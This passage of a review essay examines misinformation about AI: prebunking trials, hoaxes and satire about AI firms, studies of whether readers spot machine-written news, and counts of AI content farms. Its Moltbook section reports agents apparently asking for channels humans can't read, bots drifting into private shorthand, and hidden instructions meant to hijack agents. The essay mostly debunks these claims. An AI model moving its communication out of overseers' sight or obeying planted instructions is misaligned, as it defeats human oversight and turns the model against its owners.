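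In the first study, with 100,000 accounts in each group, about 0.47% of the tweets containing links in both groups pointed to unreliable sites. A follow-up survey that tested how well people recognised manipulative posts drew only 68 valid responses and found no benefit. The second study, with almost 324,000 accounts in each group, tracked anger, fear and sadness in tweets and retweets from two days before the campaign began until shortly after, and found no reduction in these emotions.

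Few of the people in the study can have seen the video, so these results don't show that it failed. To protect privacy, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the listed accounts and filled the remaining places with other users. About a quarter of the users it targeted saw the video. So at most roughly 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had seen it, and nobody knows which ones.

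With so few people watching the video, the group average would hide most of any effect it had. If the video cut links to unreliable sites by a tenth among people who watched it, and 7.5% of the group watched, the average would drop from 47 in every 10,000 tweets with links to about 46.6. In the first study, the two groups differed by about that much in the opposite direction.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also reanalysed the second study over different periods, from an hour on each side of the launch to the whole span of the data. Some periods showed statistically significant effects, but these were inconsistent and sometimes in opposite directions. A team that chose a single convenient period could have reported a success or a failure, which is a good reason to distrust any field trial that did not fix its time window in advance.

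Even a video that everyone watched might do little to reduce the sharing of false stories, because it can only help when someone would otherwise have shared a story by mistake and sees that story before the lesson fades. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research suggesting that few people share false stories by mistake, and that most who share them do so for political reasons or out of habit. They also describe a quiz about spotting internet trolls that reduced retweets of everything for a week. People may have become more careful, or just less sure of what to trust.

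The most positive field result comes from the Instagram campaign, which reached 375,597 users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, the researchers polled some of those who had watched at least half of the video, along with a control group, chosen by birth month, that had not seen it. Respondents read one made-up headline and chose which technique it used, fearmongering or a false dilemma. In each group 403 people answered, and 59.6% of the viewers and 38.2% of the control group correctly chose fearmongering, a difference of 21 percentage points. In a second poll five months later, answered by 244 viewers and 432 people in the control group, the difference was 22 points.

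That is a large gap for a 19-second advertisement, but the video may not have caused all of it. The viewers, unlike the control group, had chosen to keep watching a video about manipulation, and people who do that may already know more about the subject. The fact that the gap lasted also supports this explanation. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that the effect of a similar video on emotional manipulation had faded within 48 hours in earlier research, whereas a difference in who was watching would not fade. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest instead that the gap lasted because a lesson about a single technique is easy to remember, although they acknowledge that the more motivated users may have answered the later poll.

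The control group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so many people may not have known what the two terms meant. The poll also had no "not manipulative" option and no ordinary headline, so it could show that people recognised fearmongering but not that they could tell it from honest reporting.

Only 12% of the users the advertisement reached watched half of it. If the video caused the whole 21-point gap, and people who scrolled past learned nothing, the average gain across everyone it reached was about 2.6 points. This is closer to the result of an earlier, better-controlled experiment on YouTube, where inoculation videos improved recognition of techniques by 5 to 10 points within a day. The advertisement could still be worth running for so small a gain, because a thousand showings cost $8.25, or about 16 cents for each person who watched half of the video.

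The authors' interests matter somewhat in judging these studies. Google's Jigsaw unit, which promotes prebunking, paid for the Instagram study. However, two of that study's five authors, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, also worked on the Twitter studies and published those disappointing results in full.

### Satire, hoaxes and false stories about AI

None of these feed and field trials set out to test prebunking against satire, technology hoaxes or false stories about AI. Its effect on them has to be inferred, and depends largely on whether such stories use the techniques that the training covers.

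Researchers have studied emotional language more than any other technique, and it is common in health misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument in misinformation than in factual material. Much of satire's humour, however, comes from reporting something absurd in the flat tone of a news agency. Neither Panorama's interview about DeepSeek's Soviet code nor the story of the missing plane in the cave contained anything frightening. Someone looking for emotional language would probably not have flagged either.

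The same lesson could make people distrust true reports. News of a serious AI accident, or a sincere warning from a researcher who expects one, is likely to sound alarming. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that content can be emotionally charged without being deceptive, and say that inoculation should only make people aware of attempts to influence their emotions. But a viewer who remembers only that frightening headlines are suspect might discount accurate reports about AI risk.

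Training about fake experts fits some fabricated stories better. Biddlestone and colleagues define the technique as using false or exaggerated credentials to appear competent, which describes the invented NASA engineer at Space Daily. Their video on fake experts helped people detect posts that used the technique, but did not clearly make them better at telling those posts from legitimate ones. AI news would be a hard test, because most readers have never heard of the real experts either. Even readers who know that credentials can be faked would have to look the person up to check. Hoaxes such as Panorama's, which attributed invented quotes to a real company founder, don't use the technique.

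Some satire uses the techniques that prebunking trains readers to spot, but for honest purposes. A satirist who mocks a politician often exaggerates the politician's views into a straw man. Readers trained to spot straw men might reject the literal claim, but they might also conclude that the writer was trying to deceive them and mistake the joke for propaganda.

Impersonation is probably the most relevant technique, and some inoculation games already cover it. When a satirical story reappears on a page named like a local news outlet, it fools readers mainly because of that name. A lesson on impersonation could teach people to read the page's description of itself before believing an astonishing story. People don't need to know about AI to follow this advice, but it works only where the story still leads back to its source.

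Readers who can spot every manipulation technique may still not know whether a story is true. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pennycook and others, which found that inoculation improved people's ability to judge accuracy only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. With AI stories, that reminder would mainly help readers who already know something about the subject.

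A claim-based warning might work better for AI stories that keep coming back. The tale of the drone that killed its operator has circulated since 2023, so a teacher or newspaper could explain in advance that it began as a thought experiment. This would protect people only against that story, but it would give them the missing fact without making them distrust other news about military AI.

A useful trial would show participants a scrolling feed that mixes satirical, fabricated and true stories about AI, then test them again some weeks later. Researchers should ask separately whether participants believed each story and whether they thought it was a joke. Some of the true stories should be as strange as the one about Albania's "pregnant" minister, because participants would be most likely to reject those if the training had only made them suspicious.

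## Case reports of AI stories wrongly taken as news

Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence about AI stories consists mostly of individual cases. These show how an invented story reaches people who can't easily tell it is invented, but not how often readers mistake such stories for fact. In most of the cases, the invented part was attached to something true, and people exposed it by checking a fact or a source.

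### Satire that lost its context

Panorama's spoof about DeepSeek named a real scientist, Viktor Glushkov, as the leader of the 1985 Soviet team. Bryanski notes that Glushkov did develop a data-processing network to help run the Soviet planned economy, and that some Russian scientists see early features of artificial intelligence in it. But Glushkov died in 1982, so anyone at Rossiya One who looked him up would have had reason to doubt the story, even without knowing anything about AI.

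The broadcaster also missed or ignored the fact that Panorama calls itself satirical, and influential social media accounts spread the claim too. Bryanski links the story's success to Russian nostalgia for a lost age of technological supremacy. Reuters told its readers the story was a spoof, but Bryanski mentions no correction on Rossiya One.

Insiders can also confuse outsiders by keeping a joke going. In June 2026, after the French AI company Mistral renamed its Le Chat chatbot Vibe, Reddit users invented a model called Le Chaton Fat. They advertised its "maximum chonk" and speed of 1,000 meows per second. Others added fake launch announcements and charts in which it beat models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people outside the industry began asking whether it was real, according to Business Insider's *Why Tech Insiders Can’t Stop Talking About Mistral’s ‘Le Chaton Fat’* (2026).

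The meows were an obvious style cue, but someone who saw only a chart would have missed them. The name was a weaker cue than it looks, because Mistral's real chatbot had been called "the cat". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined in instead of clearing the matter up, posting that the model was actually called "le gros chaton". That left journalists to explain the joke, including Lellouche (2026) in *Le Chaton Fat*, an article for the French technology site Numerama.

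Even a correction can leave readers with a wrong idea about AI. The invented model supposedly had more than 30 trillion parameters, and Business Insider described that figure as a measure of accuracy. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, so counting them measures the model's size rather than its accuracy.

Some satire about AI looks convincing but is not known to have led to a false report. The Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers, a website launched in 2025, parodies organisations that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Its front page, *Who aligns the aligners?*, offers to merge all the other centres into one and displays about 30 of their logos. It also counts down to the centre's next prediction of when human-level AI will arrive, and claims a newsletter audience of 250,000 AI agents and three humans.

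A visitor who reads those lines will get the joke, but one who only glances at the calm design and familiar logos may not. According to The Verge's *Aligning those who align AI, one satirical website at a time*, the swirling background spells "bullshit" after 30 seconds. Louis Barclay, one of the two founders, stayed in character even when talking to the reporter. The article's headline calls the site satirical, so anyone who learned of it there was told from the start.

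A similar parody did fool people when its author described it aloud. Linch, who then made grants for AI safety work, created Open Asteroid Impact, a fictional start-up that steers asteroids towards Earth to mine them. It claims to do this for safety, because less responsible competitors would otherwise do it first, which mocks an argument that AI companies make for building powerful systems. Before the website appeared on April Fools' Day in 2024, Linch talked about the start-up at parties as though it were a real job. At one party, with no website or April date to warn them, several people sincerely congratulated Linch and a venture capitalist asked for contact details.

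### Invented insiders

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a food delivery company. The user wrote that the company's software gave each driver a "desperation score". According to the post, drivers who logged on late and immediately accepted badly paid orders scored high, and the software then hid better-paid orders from them on the theory that they would work for less.

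The reporter Casey Newton contacted the user and later described the exchange in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. When Newton asked for proof, the user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page document marked "Confidential" on every page, which described an AI system called AllocNet-T. Newton admits he found the document convincing at first, because its charts and formulas resembled those in real AI papers that he had perhaps only half understood. Its length made it more convincing, since until recently few people would have spent so much time on a forgery.

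Other cues required no technical knowledge. The user's messages contained spelling mistakes, though the original post had no such mistakes. The user also could not suggest a colleague who might explain the document, and pressed Newton about when the story would run. The document backed up every accusation in the post, even those unrelated to scoring drivers, and ended with plans to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments.

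Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect the invisible watermark that Google's tools put in images they make. The check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user replied "Thats ok. Bye". A former engineer at a ride-sharing company found further mistakes in the document. The engineer explained that such companies write narrow reports on particular experiments and don't put sinister plans in writing.

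By then the post had 86,000 upvotes on Reddit, and a screenshot of it had more than 36 million views on X. Jones (2026) wrote in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had lent the claims credibility. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, had reposted a screenshot to deny that it described his company. On 6 January, Pringle (2026) reported the denial in *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim* and called the post's legitimacy "up for debate", but noted that Platformer had declared it a hoax.

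Newton showed that the user faked the badge, which leaves no reason to trust the rest. He did not show that every accusation was false. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied the accusations, but they would probably have done so even if the claims were true. The accusations also resembled things that delivery companies had really done. Platformer cites DoorDash taking drivers' tips and Uber using a secret tool to evade the authorities. Readers may be right to suspect delivery apps of using data against drivers, but this document is not evidence of it.

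In a post on X with no supporting documents, an invented French researcher announced that she was leaving Mistral for Anthropic in San Francisco, and complained about French taxes and bureaucracy. She wrote that finance ministry officials had told her France could never lead in AI because data centres had too large a carbon footprint. Laurent Wauquiez, a former minister and potential presidential candidate, shared the post as evidence that bad policy was driving talent away.

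The profile had a photograph, professional credentials and a blue check mark, which X sells to subscribers. But the account was new, and people who searched LinkedIn and elsewhere for her work history found nothing. Her name closely resembled that of a real academic with a different biography. The account eventually disappeared, according to Statement's *The Perfect Story That Never Happened*.

This is the least well documented of the recent hoaxes. Statement's article is a commentary that doesn't say who checked the account, only that the researcher "did not appear to exist". It treats the episode as a sign of what misinformation will look like in the age of AI, but gives no evidence that AI wrote the post, which a person with a grievance about French taxes could easily have written.

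### Moltbook and the "secret language"

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a person, such as sending messages or using software. Readers may have mistaken people on Moltbook for machines, whereas in the two hoaxes they mistook an invented person for a real one.

Within days, screenshots from Moltbook showed AI agents founding a religion called Crustafarianism, discussing their own consciousness, declaring humans obsolete and asking for channels that people couldn't read. Elon Musk saw the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also impressed but later called the site a "dumpster fire" (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*).

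Nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone with some technical skill could post as any agent. They also found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had directed his own agent to register a million agents.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, traced the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook posts about private channels. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). His findings are the most direct evidence that people staged some of the famous posts.

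Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence on a larger scale by studying the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person, by contrast, could tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length:

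coefficient of variation = standard deviation of gaps ÷ average gap

A perfectly regular account scores 0, and a more erratic one scores higher. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. The table shows which kind of account first posted on each of six viral themes.

| Theme | Timing of the account that posted first |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular (above 1) |
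| Crustafarianism | Very irregular (above 2) |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular (above 2) |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to tell |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to tell |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", which is more than these results can support. Only 26.5% of the accounts that Li could classify looked autonomous, so a random sample of four classifiable accounts would have a 29% chance (0.735⁴) of including none that looked autonomous. The four classifiable accounts in the table may therefore have been no more human-influenced than usual.

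Irregular timing can have other causes. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. Suppose an agent otherwise posted every four hours, and the shutdown caused one of the ten gaps between its posts. Its score would be 1.5, and it would count as human-prompted unless the analysis left that gap out.

AI systems wrote much of what appeared on Moltbook. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that comments arrived too quickly for people to have written them all. The author's own agent, when asked to join in, produced similar comments. But the article warns that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

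Some sceptics went further. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which Cobus Greyling, of the software company Kore.ai, said that nothing happened on the site "without explicit human direction". People did set up the agents and tell them how to behave, but an agent that wakes on a timer and decides what to post isn't following explicit directions for each post.

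Even the genuine screenshots gave a misleading idea of the forum. By Li's count, posts hostile to humans made up 0.43% of the total before the shutdown and 0.14% after it.

One confession about Moltbook may itself have been a joke. Karpathy had shared a viral post about bots planning a platform that humans couldn't read. Peter Girnus then claimed on X to have written the post in 20 minutes, according to Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* (2026). Complex qualified the claim with "if what Girnus claims is true" but still used it as evidence that people had fooled others.

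Girnus's confession is unconfirmed and quite possibly satire. He is a security researcher who often posts satirical monologues on X in the voice of invented technology workers, and Complex offers no evidence beyond his word. Stewart also gives a competing account, finding that the best-known posts about private channels came from marketers or never existed. If the confession was satire, some readers relied on another invented story to learn that AI agents had not written the manifesto.

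The talk of private channels also repeated a misunderstanding from 2017. That year, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The bots got no reward for sticking to English, so they drifted into a shorthand in which repeated words carried meaning. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented their own language, and many suggested that the company had acted out of fear.

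Kahn corrected the story with help from Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers. The shorthand was real, but the team didn't panic or end the research. It changed the set-up because it wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Similar codes have emerged in other experiments where AI agents have to cooperate, so dismissing the whole story as invented would also have been wrong.

Batra thinks the agents on Moltbook had probably absorbed the coverage of the 2017 experiment from their training data, along with a great deal of science fiction. On this explanation, an agent asks for a private channel because bots do so in the stories it learned from. Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". If Batra is right, a misleading news story about AI can lead later AI systems to write things that seem to confirm it.

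### Which way the stories mislead

Some invented stories make AI look less powerful or less dangerous. One concerned Builder.ai, a British company that sold app development and became insolvent in 2025. Viral posts claimed that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees and found that the company had built a real code generator on top of existing language models. It also used hundreds of human developers, but they built apps for customers and did not pose as an AI.

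The table shows what someone would get wrong by believing each story. One of them, the US Air Force drone story, began as a thought experiment.

| Story | Mistaken belief | Effect on the picture of AI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Soviet code | A new AI system runs on code from 1985 | Recent progress looks smaller |
| Le Chaton Fat | Mistral has overtaken its American rivals | More capable |
| The alignment centre | Alignment groups have a centre to coordinate them | Little effect on AI itself; safety work looks foolish |
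| Desperation score | A leaked document proves that AI picks out desperate drivers to underpay | More capable and more harmful |
| The French researcher | A named expert has left France over its policies | No effect on AI itself; French policy looks worse |
| Moltbook's viral posts | Agents are plotting and developing beliefs on their own | More capable and more harmful |
| Facebook's chatbots | Engineers lost control and pulled the plug | More capable and more harmful |
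| The Air Force drone | An AI drone killed its operator | More harmful |
| Builder.ai | The company had no working AI | Less capable |

Corrections can also mislead if readers infer too much from them. Someone who learns that people staged posts on Moltbook might conclude that autonomous agents are a fantasy. Stewart, who had exposed some of those posts, told Huamani that such agents were "not science fiction". Kahn makes a related point about safety. Even agents that were only imitating a plot could do damage by acting it out, because they could use software on their owners' computers. One analysis also found hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents in 2.6% of posts.

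### A satire with the true sentences marked

In some satire about AI, the event is real and only the reactions are invented. The Daily Beast's *Trump Cuts Off Female Reporter to Rant About ‘Renaming’ AI* (2026) describes President Trump talking about renaming AI during an appearance outside the West Wing in September 2026. His preferred term was "super intelligence", or SI. Two months later he was still trying to mandate it, which annoyed some conservatives, according to DePaolo's *Trump Slammed By Conservatives for Demanding AI Be Called SI* (2026).

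The Super Intelligencer (2026) is a satirical online newspaper about this policy. The lead story of its 9 November issue says that the president corrected a reporter who said "AI", and that a nationwide rollout of the policy would follow "One Conversation At A Time". The table paraphrases the article's 13 sentences in order.

| Sentence | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy is now at its most effective, with the president correcting people in person | Real policy, comic verdict |
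| 2 | Miranda Devine of the New York Post says "AI" on her podcast and the president interjects "SI" | True |
| 3 | Devine apologises at once | True |
| 4 | She says sorry, uses the approved term and goes on | True |
| 5 | Policy analysts call the method a breakthrough | Invented |
| 6 | Applying it on a larger scale will be difficult | Joke |
| 7 | The Defense Secretary and others have kept saying "AI" | Given as fact, credited to MIT Technology Review |
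| 8 | Officials estimate that the president must talk to every adult in the country | Invented |
| 9–12 | A dialect coach says that people obey only within earshot | Invented, as the article admits |
| 13 | The White House considers turning the president into a browser extension | Invented |

James (2026), in *Miranda Devine Apologizes to Trump's Face for Saying "AI"*, confirms the apology, and The Super Intelligencer's article prints the exchange with a link to a news report. Seven of the article's 13 sentences, a little under half of its words, are invented, and all seven describe reactions to the apology. Someone who read only the first half of the headline and believed it would be right.

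Several shorter items contain even less invention. One quotes Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, assuring lenders that its new "Super Intelligence" section doesn't change its requirements. Another describes a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they use super intelligence, "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence". The newspaper links to a source for both quotations. A third reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, the exception being Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B, a nonprofit news organisation, also reported that Harwood was the industry's only win.

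The newspaper carries a satire notice in a box at the bottom, but part of it is wrong. The newspaper states in the notice that every person quoted outside the box is invented, yet it quotes Devine and the president in the lead story and Elon Musk in the item on data centres. A reader who trusted the notice would conclude that a real conversation never took place.

Satire that adds invented reactions to a real event is also hard for researchers to study. A study that treated every claim in the article as false would mark readers correct for saying the apology never happened, although it did. Researchers would need to check and score each claim separately, and ask whether readers could tell the event from the invented reactions, because readers could recognise the article as satire and still get the facts wrong.

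### Why cases can't show how often readers are fooled

Journalists write about invented stories that have spread, so collections of cases leave out those that didn't. Suppose a satirical site publishes 500 stories about AI and a television channel reports one of them as fact. The broadcast will become a well-known case, and the other 499 stories will go unrecorded. A reader who knew only the famous case would greatly overestimate how often news outlets report satire as fact.

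Other mistakes are missing because they went unreported. A fake that nobody has exposed can't appear on a list of fakes. Reporters also don't usually hear about someone who read a true account of an AI accident, took it for a joke and moved on. So the cases can't show whether taking true accounts for jokes is rarer than believing fakes, or only less visible.

The same selection makes it hard to say why a story spread. Jones attributes the success of the delivery hoax to a widespread belief that algorithms secretly cheat consumers, and Statement explains the French researcher's popularity in much the same way. Both explanations are plausible, but many invented stories probably fit what people already believe and still attract no attention. To test the explanation, a researcher would need a complete set of stories, such as everything Panorama published about AI in a year, and could then compare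 those that other outlets repeated as fact with those they ignored.

Reach figures don't measure how many people believed a story. A view on X means that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. The delivery screenshot's 36 million views came partly from people who doubted it, people who scrolled past and journalists who were checking it. An upvote is closer to approval, but it can also mean that a reader thinks the story is interesting if true. Xu's angry denial brought the accusation to still more people. Many of those who spread the Le Chaton Fat story knew it was a joke, so its popularity is very weak evidence of how many people thought the model existed.

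## Studies of machine-written news and the falling cost of fakes

Readers are poor at telling whether a news story was written by a person or by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They are better at telling whether the story is true. Judging truth matters more, because someone who believes an accurate story written by a machine is not misinformed.

### Who wrote it, and is it true?

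For *Can Humans Tell?* (April 2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl had volunteers read short news items on a website called JudgeGPT and rate each on two separate sliders, one from "machine" to "human" and the other from "fake" to "legitimate". Six language models wrote the machine items, and the human-written ones came from established news outlets and databases of known misinformation. The paper reports 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people.

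On average, people rated machine-written and human-written items almost the same on the authorship slider, and the difference of 0.04 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. Text from small models that anyone can download passed for human writing about as well as text from OpenAI's larger models. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, which Loth and colleagues attributed to fatigue.

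The paper's conclusion that humans "cannot" tell machine-written items from human ones is too strong. About 98% of the items were machine-written. If people saw them in that proportion, fewer than 50 judgements concerned human writing, which may be too few to detect a modest ability to tell the difference.

In August the same researchers published *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which analyses 2,438 judgements by 504 people. An answer counted as right if the slider was on the correct side of the middle. By that measure, people recognised 58.4% of machine-written items as machine-written and 68.1% of fake items as fake. The table gives a finer breakdown.

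| | Right about who wrote it | Right about whether it was true |
|---|---|---|
| True items written by a machine | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| False items written by a machine | 58.6% | 75.1% |
| Answers within 34 seconds | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| Slower answers | 56.4% | 74.1% |

In the first two rows, people correctly called 75.1% of the false machine-written items false and mislabelled 34.2% of the true ones as false. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 for discernment of truth, with a slight lean towards answering "false". So they could tell true from false moderately well, though they were largely guessing who or what had written the texts.

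The 58.4% can't be turned into a d′ in the same way, because the paper doesn't report how many human-written items people took for machine-written.

People also seem to have taken falsehood as a sign that a machine wrote the story. They were 14 percentage points more likely to recognise a machine's work when the story was false, which fits readers' scepticism about stories labelled "AI-generated". People who took longer did better on both questions, but the extra time may not be the reason, because they chose their own pace and careful readers may also be better informed.

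The percentages are inconsistent. Fast and slow answers each make up about half of the total, so accuracy on authorship should be about 52% overall. But at least 96% of the judgements concerned machine-written text, and if people got 58.4% of those right, overall accuracy must be at least 56%. A safer summary is that people were right about authorship slightly more than half the time and about truth roughly 70% of the time.

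The results on fatigue are even less reliable. In the August analysis, accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30, while recognition of machine writing stayed at about 56%. The April paper reported that the decline began later, after about 30 items. The average participant judged fewer than five items, so the figures for later items must come from a small and unusually persistent group.

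### One dataset behind both papers

The April and August papers cite the same archived dataset, and their numbers are further evidence that their data overlap. The statistics in April's comparison of the six models imply 2,355 judgements of machine-written text. That is more than the 2,318 judgements in the whole April paper, but it exactly matches the sum of the August paper's counts for each model. The two papers should therefore count as one study.

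The number of participants is also unclear. According to the April paper, everyone judged at least five items, so 1,054 people would have produced at least 5,270 judgements, but the 2,318 judgements it reports could have come from at most 463 people.

The papers differ on who judges news accurately. In the April paper, people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate about both authorship (a correlation of 0.35) and truth (0.29). In the August paper, such people were more suspicious of machine authorship but hardly more accurate. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) had reported the same correlations as the April paper in January, from only 154 participants, so the April figures may simply be the old ones. Also, when nearly every item is machine-written, people who suspect machine authorship can score well on authorship without being able to tell machine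 writing from human writing.

The models in these papers, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2, all date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind those now in use. I know of no comparable test of readers on text from 2026 models. Newer models write better, but readers have had two more years to get used to machine prose, so I would not assume the task has become harder for everyone.

Practice can help people recognize machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a human or by GPT-4o or another model of that time. A majority vote among five frequent users of language models got only one article wrong, even though some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased to disguise them. However, a majority vote can be more accurate than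 the individual voters. Five people who were each right 93% of the time, and who made their mistakes independently, would also get about one article in 300 wrong by majority vote.

Professional experience with a kind of text seems to help people recognize AI writing less than experience with language models does. In one study in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers tried to tell AI academic writing from human academic writing. They identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance.

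Software can still find clues in machine prose that most readers miss. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a document and a simple prompt asking who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 texts by people. In 2024, GPT-4o had identified the authorship of prose correctly only 55% of the time, on a smaller sample.

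Like an "AI-generated" label, such a tool shows who wrote a story but not whether it is true. These tests also used only text, but images and video offer different clues.

### When effort stops being evidence

Now that machines can write quickly, a detailed document is also weaker evidence that its sender is genuine. Reporters and readers have long relied on this clue because a document like the one in the food delivery hoax used to take days to forge.

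An example with invented numbers shows how much of this evidence can disappear. Suppose 1,000 anonymous people tell a reporter that they work at AI companies. Of these, 200 are genuine and 800 are hoaxers, so any one of them has a 20% chance of being genuine. The reporter asks everyone for a detailed internal document, and 100 of the genuine sources can supply one.

If forgery is hard and only 1% of hoaxers manage it, the reporter also receives 8 forgeries. Of the 108 people with a document, 100 are genuine, or about 93%. If AI lets 40% of hoaxers produce a document, there are 320 forgeries, and only 100 of the 420 people with a document are genuine, or about 24%. The general rule is:

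odds with a document = odds before × (share of genuine sources who can supply one ÷ share of hoaxers who can)

| Hoaxers who can supply a document | The document multiplies the odds by | Probability that the source is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 93% |
| 5% | 10 | 71% |
| 10% | 5 | 56% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |

Most of the damage occurs while few hoaxers can forge the document. Once one in ten can, a reporter who receives one has not much better than an even chance of judging correctly whether it is genuine.

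This hurts genuine sources even though their documents are as good as ever. A reporter who publishes only when at least 90% sure would trust all 100 genuine sources in the first row of the table and none in the other rows. One of those sources might have real evidence of an AI accident.

Detection software could restore some of the document's value as evidence. If it caught 97% of the 320 forgeries, about 10 would get through, and about 91% of the people whose documents passed would be genuine. But real companies use AI to write documents too. If half of the genuine documents were machine-written, the software would also flag nearly half of the genuine documents. Desai and colleagues tested essays, news, fiction and academic writing, not leaked company papers, so the detection rate for leaked papers could be lower.

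The real percentages are unknown, and the effort put into a document never proved that it was genuine. Careful forgers existed before language models, and insiders can still catch the mistakes of careless ones, as a former engineer did with the delivery document. The argument is still a reason for reporters to give less weight to a document's length and polish and more to things that are still hard to fake, such as a colleague they can meet.

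A professional profile is no longer good evidence that a journalist is real. Some operators of AI-written news sites create LinkedIn profiles for invented journalists, the French investigative journalist Jean-Marc Manach says in Jordaan (2026), *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Manach checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, who owns the site, and which other sites share its advertising account. Operators can't easily avoid the last check, because they need an account that pays out to make money from advertising.

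### How many generated news sites there are

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Software flags possible sites, and analysts remove those flagged by mistake. To count, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI-written material without clearly disclosing it, and look as though people write it. NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

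By July NewsGuard had counted 3,749 sites in 16 languages, according to Jordaan. Manach, who writes for the French site Next, had by then found about 15,000 in French alone. His list had about 75 sites in May 2024, 1,000 in February 2025 and, according to Press Gazette, more than 4,000 in July 2025. Part of that growth must come from more searching, since Manach's students and then a newspaper's fact-checkers began helping him.

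Manach's count is four times NewsGuard's even though it covers only one language, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. Manach does not use automatic detectors, and his list includes "link farms", networks of sites that exist to push other sites up the search results by linking to them. Fewer than 300 publishers launched more than three-quarters of the sites, many of which may have almost no readers.

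Many of the sites translate or paraphrase real journalism, which may be theft but doesn't necessarily mislead anyone about events. Others invent news. "News 24", a site on NewsGuard's list, reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl over the choice of half-time singer, although the company doesn't sponsor the event.

Most operators seem to want advertising money rather than political influence. NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 sites on its list, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that builds imitations of local newspapers.

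Figures on invented journalists are patchier. Manach told Jordaan that half of the journalists on some websites of one of France's three main internet media groups did not exist. The figure covers only some sites in one group, so it is weak evidence about the news in general.

Some companies buy a real news outlet's name instead of inventing one. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists the sites of a company that buys struggling news outlets and fills them with AI-generated articles. Regular readers see a familiar name above the articles and have no obvious reason to notice the change of owner. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company stopped publishing, at least for the time being, after an investigation by the technology site Futurism.

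These totals don't show how much machine-written satire there is. NewsGuard classifies sites by who writes their material and whether they disclose it, so a site full of generated jokes could count as a content farm unless it disclosed that AI wrote them.

### Does more supply mean more readers?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They said people who wanted false stories could already find more than they had time to read, and most other people saw few of them. On this view, demand and attention determine what spreads, so making false stories cheaper to produce only adds to an existing surplus.

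Counts of sites are weak evidence that the audience for them has grown, because a site counts even if nobody reads it. Traffic is better evidence. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that the advertising measurement firm DoubleVerify found more than five times as many low-quality AI-generated sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and four times as much traffic to them. If the audience for such sites were fixed, the average site would have lost more than four-fifths of its traffic, but it lost only a fifth, or somewhat more.

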